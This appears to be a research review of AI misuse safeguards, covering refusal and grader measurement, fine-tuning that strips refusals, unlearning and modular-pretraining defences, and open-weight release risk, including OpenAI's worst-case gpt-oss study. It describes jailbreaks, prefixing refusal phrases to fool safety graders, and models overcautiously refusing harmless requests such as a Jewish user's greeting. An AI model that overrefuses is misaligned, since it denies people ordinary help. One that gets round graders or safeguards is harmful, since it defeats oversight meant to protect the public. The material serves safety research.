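A low refusal rate can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports that GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only 46 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, but attempts to get harmful help succeeded 2.7 percent of the time. Most of the other responses were presumably vague, evasive or harmless.

A model can also give an on-topic answer that is useless. When CAISI used jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, the answers often became less detailed. CAISI's biology test measures how fully a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A confident, made-up answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it would waste a misuser's time.

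The opposite error is to miss real help that a model gave. In 15 percent of responses in Hadley's pilot, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. An automated grader may count such a response as a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the examples that developers use to train these graders and found that refusal wording almost never appears together with harmful content. In one collection the two never appeared together, and in another 0.58 percent of refusals contained harmful content. Graders trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as proof that a response is safe, and adding a refusal phrase to the start of a harmful response sometimes changed their verdict to harmless.

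Some kinds of misuse receive little testing. Hadley argues that governments and developers check whether models help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, but have no systematic programme for conventional terrorism. The American government's testing agreements with the large AI companies cover only the cyber, biological and chemical risks. Ryan Brobst makes a similar complaint in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, noting that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and ordinary explosives.

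The criticism seems fair, although there has been some research on the subject. FAR.AI included terrorism in its test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested whether AI would help with shootings and similar attacks. But these were one-off tests by private groups. Hadley's own pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on his organisation's list, with one question and one answer each time. It also counted every answer to a self-described researcher as a failure, even though some real researchers need those answers.

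Testing has also been uneven across countries. According to Just Security, the British institute's publications covered only American systems until 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but did not publish the results for months.

### What refusals cost everyone else

Llama-3-8B refused to help a user plan a website for debate and free speech. It also refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the model refused 2.8 percent of prompts in a collection of harmless texts about social groups. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low refusal rate can affect many of them. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a model that refused 2.8 percent of the rest would refuse about 28 legitimate requests for every harmful one it received.

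Overly broad refusals most affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Yuan and colleagues point out that a model that refused everything close to dangerous biology would block a great deal of teaching and research. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) argues that tests of biology assistants should therefore measure both how much a safeguard reduces risk and how much legitimate access it takes away.

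Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, there was almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe responses to harmful ones. Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still responded unsafely to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both. Making a particular model more cautious would probably lead it to refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, but a developer with better training methods can evidently do better on both measures.

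OpenAI's comparison of paired models supports this. On 620 biology prompts, the newer method was as safe as refusal training, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain arises because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition, but a general explanation still helps a student more than an apology does.

### Casual misusers and determined ones

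Defenders of refusal training can argue that most people who misuse a model do so on impulse and give up when it declines. Sceptics can reply that these impulsive users cause little of the harm. Both would be right if, for example, 90 of every 100 misusers gave up at the first refusal but the other ten caused 80 percent of the harm. Refusals would then stop 90 percent of the misusers but only 20 percent of the harm. Nobody has measured these proportions for any kind of misuse.

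The case for refusals is probably strongest for sexual deepfakes, because many of their makers are unskilled minors and each image can seriously harm its victim. Casual misusers may well cause much of the harm from impulsive harassment too, and refusals could prevent some of the harm in both cases even if other users would get around them.

The sceptics are more convincing about state-backed hacking and organised fraud. Professionals have the time and money to work around refusals, and they can try other models. With fraud, a model also has little basis for refusing, since phishing emails resemble ordinary ones.

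It is harder to judge how well refusal training protects against mass-casualty weapons. Only a very determined person would attempt one, but that person might have no technical skill. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, few of the novices reported trouble with safeguards, though some may never have met a refusal. They could also switch between several companies' models, as a real misuser could. But the British institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours an expert took to defeat the best safeguards on biology. The institute also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before weaker or unprotected models catch up.

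Lone attackers with conventional weapons are often determined but unskilled too. Kaun (2026), in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three classmates in 2025 after discussing his plans at length with ChatGPT. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that people with few resources can do great harm, but they don't show that a refusal would have prevented it, since a stabbing takes no technical knowledge. Information probably matters more for bombs. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, far more than the Boston Marathon bombing, and Brobst attributes much of the difference to what the attackers knew.

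Hadley thinks encouragement matters as well as information, because a model that takes a plan seriously can remove a person's doubts over a long conversation. If so, a refusal could help even when the person doesn't need the information it withholds. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test, Claude discouraged researchers posing as attackers in 76 percent of its responses, and it often offered a crisis helpline when it refused. The test doesn't show whether a real attacker would have listened.

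## Training models to resist later modification

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals by training it further. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few harmful examples can be enough. Fine-tuning can also restore knowledge that a developer tried to suppress. Researchers have looked for training methods that make both kinds of tampering harder.

### Measuring the cost of recovery

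One measure of tamper resistance is recovery cost, the amount of fine-tuning it takes to bring a suppressed capability back to the level of an unprotected model. Researchers usually count it in tokens or training steps, and they often judge the capability by the model's loss on text from the target domain. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a higher loss means worse predictions. If L(n) is the protected model's loss after fine-tuning on n tokens, and L* is the loss of a similar unprotected model, the recovery cost is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ L*.

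This number depends on the attack as well as the model. Fine-tuning works faster with well-chosen text than with loosely related text. It also works faster with the right settings, such as the step size, which is how far each step moves the weights. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of medical knowledge in small language models, searched for the fastest step size for each model. The next smaller and larger sizes tested took longer or never reached the goal. Researchers who try only one setting can therefore overestimate how well a model resists modification.

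Casper and colleagues report that papers on new defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best held out for only several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it sounds, but it is still a reason to discount inventors' tests of their own methods. Developers seldom publish harmful fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone reported them before release.

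The result also depends on how researchers test whether a model has recovered. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of a model's training data and then fine-tuned the model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers. Their model with 521 million weights needed only 120,000 tokens to predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. But its loss on the answers to medical questions went from 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning to 1.54 above it afterwards, so it had not recovered by that test.

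### Scrambling what a finished model knows

Until about 2024, researchers mostly tried to protect models by altering them after pretraining. "Unlearning" methods fine-tune a finished model to make it worse at a subject. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less likely.

Other methods change the model's internal activity. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers that later layers use. RMU trains the model to produce something close to a fixed list of random numbers for text from the target domain, while keeping the numbers for other text nearly unchanged. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, adds small sets of extra weights at several layers. These weights push the activity caused by harmful text in a direction unrelated to its original one, so that later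 layers can no longer use it.

Both methods can make a model look ignorant, but they probably leave much of the knowledge in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can make it usable again. Results from Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, with 1.03 billion weights, show that testing a model before tampering can be misleading. After filtering alone, its loss on PubMed text was 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Adding RMU raised that gap to 4.05, but recovery still took only 150,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for filtering alone. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) also warns that a low score immediately after unlearning may mean the knowledge was suppressed rather than durably removed.

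A more ambitious approach is to train a model against simulated attackers. In latent adversarial training, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make that fine-tuning less effective. The paper described TAR as the first method to withstand its tests.

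Later testers found that stronger attacks could make such defences much less durable than reported. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Casper and colleagues suggest that these defences are weak partly because each method trains models against only a narrow class of attacks.

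### Testing the defences under the same attacks

Until recently, researchers tested each defence differently, so nobody could compare the defences. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 on how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. A convincing answer could therefore score well even if it was wrong.

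The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could have counted even if it wrecked the model. One attack tuned only for harmfulness cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59 to 18 percent, and the damaged model would probably have been of little use to a criminal.

The worst attack on each of the 21 models gave a harmfulness score above 0.74, and for unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the inventors of different defences had protected with their own methods. TAR did best, reducing the worst score by 0.12 from the unprotected model's 0.88. But the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the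 unprotected model. Some of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Few people would choose this model for ordinary work, and someone intent on misuse could download a better one.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. Four made almost no difference to the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks on the two models already trained to follow instructions. Two more, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, no better than guessing, and the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after the attacks. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

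Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was 2 percent harmful. With settings chosen for this attack, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defence the researchers tuned this way still left a score of at least 0.82. A developer could therefore reasonably use Booster to protect against a little harmful material in an otherwise ordinary dataset, but not against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

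Hossain and colleagues also tested whether harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's safeguards. Averaged over two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, the unprotected Llama model scored 0.35 for harmfulness, compared with 0.26 when it was protected by CRL, a defence that extends circuit breaking. CRL made almost no difference under malicious attacks.

Larger models were no harder to alter in a few preliminary tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights. But Hossain and colleagues tested only whether models keep refusing, and did not test models that lack the hazardous knowledge.

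### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a filtered model harder to teach. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the proxy subject and trained models from scratch on educational web pages. They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text. Filtering normally ends there, but they also used the most medical quarter of the removed text as examples of what the model should be bad at predicting.

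After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on those documents, up to five times as large as an ordinary step. The extra steps increased compute by about 2 percent. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model then needed to predict PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
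|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, adding suppression to filtering raised the number of fine-tuning tokens needed for recovery about twentyfold, from 100,000 to 2.09 million. This multiple is imprecise because each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the model with filtering alone recovered in two or three steps, compared with about 51 for the suppressed model. Suppression's advantage also grew with every increase in model size, which this imprecision would not explain.

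The timing of the suppression seems to matter more than the method. Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the same documents after pretraining a model with 521 million weights. This raised the effort needed to undo the suppression by only about 5 percent, compared with more than thirteenfold for suppression during pretraining.

The model lost little ability outside medicine. At the largest size, suppression increased the gap between the model's loss on medical answers and the unfiltered model's from 1.27 to 4.09. The same gap for biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, rose from 0.44 to 0.59. Token filtering and RMU both did more damage to the model's biology answers.

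It is unclear why suppression slows relearning. It may remove more of the remaining medical knowledge, or it may arrange the model's internal workings so that medicine is harder to learn. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that these possibilities are distinct, using mathematical examples in which a model has no information about the excluded data and still recovers in a single step. It concludes that any guarantee of tamper resistance must also limit how fine-tuning proceeds. Proving that a model lacks the information therefore does not prove that it will relearn slowly, though the examples do not imply that filtered models usually recover so fast.

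Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, on a proxy subject, and every model recovered within the budget they tested. When they continued the attack on the two largest models, the suppressed models stayed worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but by the end they were no worse than models with token filtering. The advantage over token filtering may therefore be mostly that suppression slows the early part of the attack.

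### Why filtering took 100,000 tokens to undo in one study and withstood 300 million in another

O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed to undo document filtering. As a baseline for their own design, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Recovering the missing knowledge took 85 to 92 million tokens, which is between the other two figures.

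| | O'Brien and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subject | Weapons-related biology | Biology | Medicine |
| Weights in the model | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 3.7 billion | About 21 billion |
| Test | Exam questions | Predicting Wikipedia biology articles | Predicting medical papers |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
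| Recovered? | Only partly | Yes | Yes |

The figure of 305 million is the largest amount of text O'Brien and colleagues tried in their attacks, which may differ from the amount needed to recover the capability. They also used a single step size, so a better-tuned attack might have recovered more with the same text.

Model size cannot explain the whole difference, because Shilov and colleagues' model was smaller than Glarou and Jaggi's and took hundreds of times as many tokens to recover. The choice of test probably explains more of it. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, while the attacked model was trained and tested on research papers. A model can get better at predicting such papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning much medicine. This would explain how the 521-million-weight model recovered fully on PubMed text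 without improving at all on medical questions.

Models had less to gain from learning style alone on Shilov and colleagues' test, because the unfiltered model had also trained on the kind of Wikipedia article used in the test. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the unfiltered model's pretraining text, or about 137 million tokens, and recovery took roughly two thirds of that amount. Exam questions are even harder to answer from style alone, though O'Brien and colleagues' models could exploit some clues in the multiple-choice version.

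These numbers are useful mainly for comparing methods within a study. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression was stronger than filtering when they tested both in the same way, although comparing the 2.09 million tokens from one experiment with the 305 million from another would suggest the opposite.

### Putting hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Since filters miss some hazardous text, developers can instead train the model on all the text but confine the hazardous knowledge to a part of the model they can later remove.

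Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 processing units. For articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

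Restoring the lost biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of training, the same as for a model trained on data strictly filtered to exclude medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well as biology. It took only 13 million for a model altered by RMU. The method required about 5 percent more computing to bring the model to the same level on other subjects.

This design's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish, but left 144 million tokens of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Once labelled examples have taught the reserved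 part some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text apparently tends to change that part too. The leakage fell as models grew, but the largest model tested had only 64 million weights.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a model with 800 million weights a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology papers always changed the virology module but changed the general part of the model only about half the time. Switching off a module then removed most of what the model had learned about that subject.

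With each module switched on or off, the model performed about as well as one trained on data filtered to match. The researchers compared five combinations, which took five training runs with filtering but only one with modules. Four modules allow 16 combinations in principle. Virology performance stayed the same when the other modules were on. A simpler design, which trains a general model on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject, worked nearly as well but did worse when the researchers switched on several sets together.

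When half the training text had no labels, the modules did much better than filtering at limiting performance on the subjects that were supposed to be missing. Roland and colleagues expressed performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, so a lower score on those subjects is better. The model with modules scored 0.60 and the filtered model 0.85. Even a model that had never read a virology paper would score above zero, because general language skill helps it predict any text.

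The researchers also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each missing subject. The model with its modules off resisted this about as well as a model trained on filtered data, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effects of an unlearning method. This attack was small compared with the one in the Wikipedia experiment, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the capability.

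A company that hosts such a model could switch on the virology module for vetted vaccine researchers and leave it off for everyone else. The researchers would get a model that had learned virology throughout pretraining, which may work better than teaching a filtered model later. Before publishing the weights, the company would have to delete the module, since anyone who downloaded them could switch a disabled module back on. Trusted users who needed the module would then have to use the hosted version and give up some of the benefits of open weights. The company would also have to protect the complete version from theft.

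Neither design can separate knowledge that overlaps, such as the skills for attacking and repairing software. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models to be able to use hazardous information supplied in a prompt, as filtered models can. Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found that the separation improved with size, but they don't know whether it would survive the post-training that turns a model into a chatbot.

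### Whom a higher cost would stop

None of these studies measured misuse, so they don't show how a higher recovery cost would affect what people do. At the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for protein models, undoing the suppression in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would take only about 38 seconds and cost about 4 cents. Undoing document filtering alone would take two seconds.

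Recovery would cost more for a leading model, and the share of pretraining tokens it requires is a better guide to that cost than the number of tokens. That share was 0.010 percent with suppression and about 0.0005 percent without it. If the same shares held for a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, recovery would cost roughly $10,000 with suppression and $500 without it, though nobody has shown that they would hold. A cost of $10,000 would deter most teenagers and hobbyists but would be a minor expense for a government or an established criminal group, which could also assemble the training text.

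Sharing weakens even the protection against amateurs, because only one person has to undo the safeguard and post the result. Suppose 10,000 people could do this, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it. A public copy is then all but certain to appear. If making the safeguard harder to undo cuts each person's chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of people who do it falls by 90 percent, but the chance that at least one copy appears is still 63 percent. After that, anyone who wants the altered model needs only to find and download it, however hard the safeguard was to undo. This has already happened with refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

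Models with added hazardous knowledge may spread more slowly than models with their refusals removed. Some people remove refusals as a hobby and have little reason to hide it. Someone who has collected text about weapons and trained a model on it may prefer not to attract attention, and fewer people are able to do it. If only 100 people could, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the result, the chance of a public copy would be about 10 percent. Making the training harder would then meaningfully slow the spread, at least until the text or the skill became easier to obtain.

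The sharing problem is also much smaller when a company sells fine-tuning as a service, because the altered model stays on the company's computers. A customer who removes the model's safeguards cannot upload it for others, and the company can delete it. The next person who wants to misuse the model has to remove the safeguards from scratch.

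## Releasing or withholding the weights

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a language model it had deliberately trained to find security flaws in software. The company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and until then gave only selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.3 without the screening and monitoring, and can fine-tune it to stop refusing malicious tasks.

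### What a developer gives up

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that even conditions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but people soon spread copies on file-sharing networks.

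Some monitoring remains possible when people don't run the model on their own computers. Companies that offer popular open models as a service know which model each customer is using. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies, although a careful misuser would avoid them.

Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a month after its release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights, because a closed model can have weak safeguards too. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused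 none of the hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What openness offers in return

Some research is impossible without the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them in part of its safety work, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting outsiders study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Safety filters can also interfere with research, such as simulations of how people behave online, which have to include abuse.

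Besides keeping their records private, hospitals and banks that run an open model themselves get one that no supplier can alter or withdraw.

Releasing the weights also allows outside scrutiny, though less than supporters sometimes imply. Journalists and auditors can test an open model for faults its developer missed, but they can't learn from the weights what data the developer used, how it treated the workers who labelled the data, or what people do with the model. To find out whether a model's biases came from its training data, a researcher needs the data as well.

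One argument for releasing the weights is that a few companies shouldn't have the power to decide for everyone what an AI model may say. Anyone with the weights can set different rules. Open models also lower the cost of entering the market. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, an expense that firms avoid by downloading the models. They doubt that open models do much to reduce concentration in the chip market. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai thinks that advanced tools for cyber defense should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, instead of being controlled by a few closed-model companies.

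Several of these benefits depend on the same properties that allow misuse, since anyone who has the weights can modify the model and use it unobserved. A clinic can adapt it to discuss sexual health frankly and a hospital can keep its records private, but a criminal can also remove the model's refusals and a fraudster can hide what he does with it. A developer can't publish weights that give these abilities only to the clinic and the hospital. No one has measured the benefits well enough to weigh them against the harm.

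### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, older open models, search engines and other existing tools. A language model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia and the model doesn't make it easier to use.

Their framework has six steps. An analyst first specifies the threat, including who the misusers are and what resources they have. The analyst then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences exist against it. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the harm, consider how easily society could adapt its defences, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. The group applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from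 phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they weren't enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual deepfakes, because a fine-tuned open model let unskilled people make images of a particular person far more easily than Photoshop did. They judged it low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for decades, defenders could use the new ones too, and a company with a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a legitimate one.

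The second judgement dates from early 2024. Its stated assumptions included that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions now look weaker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment on the Firefox browser, whose developer publishes security fixes before they reach users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the underlying flaws and produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

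That experiment measured a capability and its price. Estimating marginal risk would also require knowing how many attackers could already do the same thing without GLM-5.3. A skilled team probably could, so the main change may be in who can afford to do it and how often. Defenders can also leave attackers less time by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Deciding on releases by marginal risk alone can let the total risk grow, because each model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of attack 5 percent easier than the best one before it. Every release passes because 5 percent is small, but after 15 releases the attack is more than twice as easy. A developer therefore also needs a limit on absolute risk, beyond which it won't publish a model even if it is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available.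 Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their framework, which doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of an open release depends on how the model compares with existing closed models in both ability and safeguards. People often defend an open release by pointing out that better closed models already exist, but this defense is weaker if misusers can't get help from those models. Suppose that 100 people want help with a harmful task that a closed model can do, and its safeguards stop 95 of them. If an open model with the same ability is released six months later and stops nobody, the number of people who get help rises from 5 to 100, even though the release hasn't advanced the state of the art. If the closed model's safeguards had stopped only 20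 people, the number would have risen from 80 to 100.

Researchers usually estimate the gap in ability between open-weight and closed models by how many months earlier a closed model reached the same level. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such estimates, and AISI has published its own. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent estimate for hacking.

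| Published | Ability | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. Its simulated networks also lack active defenders. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up.

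Barry's later estimate is slightly longer, but it concerns a newer model, GLM-5.3, and uses different tests, so it doesn't show that open models have since fallen back. Results depend heavily on the choice of test. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, which would suggest no gap. But when the security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks with several stages, it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

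Measuring the delay in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. A six-month gap between closed and open models matters more when it spans such a jump than when progress is slow. Defenders have an advantage until an open model catches up, and then attackers gain a large new capability all at once.

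AISI regards the gap as preparation time, and there is some evidence that defenders can use it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted one of the April models, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing that model, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. The delay helps an organisation only if the flaws in its software are fixed and it installs the fixes. A developer can extend this period by publishing its weights later, but only until another developer publishes a comparable model.

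Comparing models only by ability also leaves out price. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude Opus run. That attacker may not need the best model, at least where failed attempts don't alert the victim.

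### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released version, while a determined attacker will modify it. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

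The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They used OpenAI's own best training methods. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

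The comparison models were three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what someone might get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the modified version beat the approximate score for human experts. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the most capable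 of the open models, but usually by a small margin.

The training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and access to a browser seldom helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

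OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall and only a little ahead of the open models in biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what the best models could do, and this contributed to the decision to release the weights.

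The comparison with o3 is better evidence about absolute risk than marginal risk. The public couldn't use the version of o3 that never refuses, so its existence doesn't mean that misusers already had the same help. The other open models are a better baseline for marginal risk, but the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training that they didn't give those models. If someone had modified DeepSeek's model in the same way, the difference between it and gpt-oss might have been even smaller.

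Other weaknesses could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers didn't try training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins, so the study measured capability rather than misuse. Open models have also improved at hacking since 2025, so a developer that cited gpt-oss's failures to justify a release now would be using an outdated baseline. The researchers warned that a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level.

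### Why the gpt-oss filter seemed to do nothing

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data. It reused a filter from its earlier model GPT-4o for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of that cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't reduced in this way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better at biology, but the two models scored about the same.

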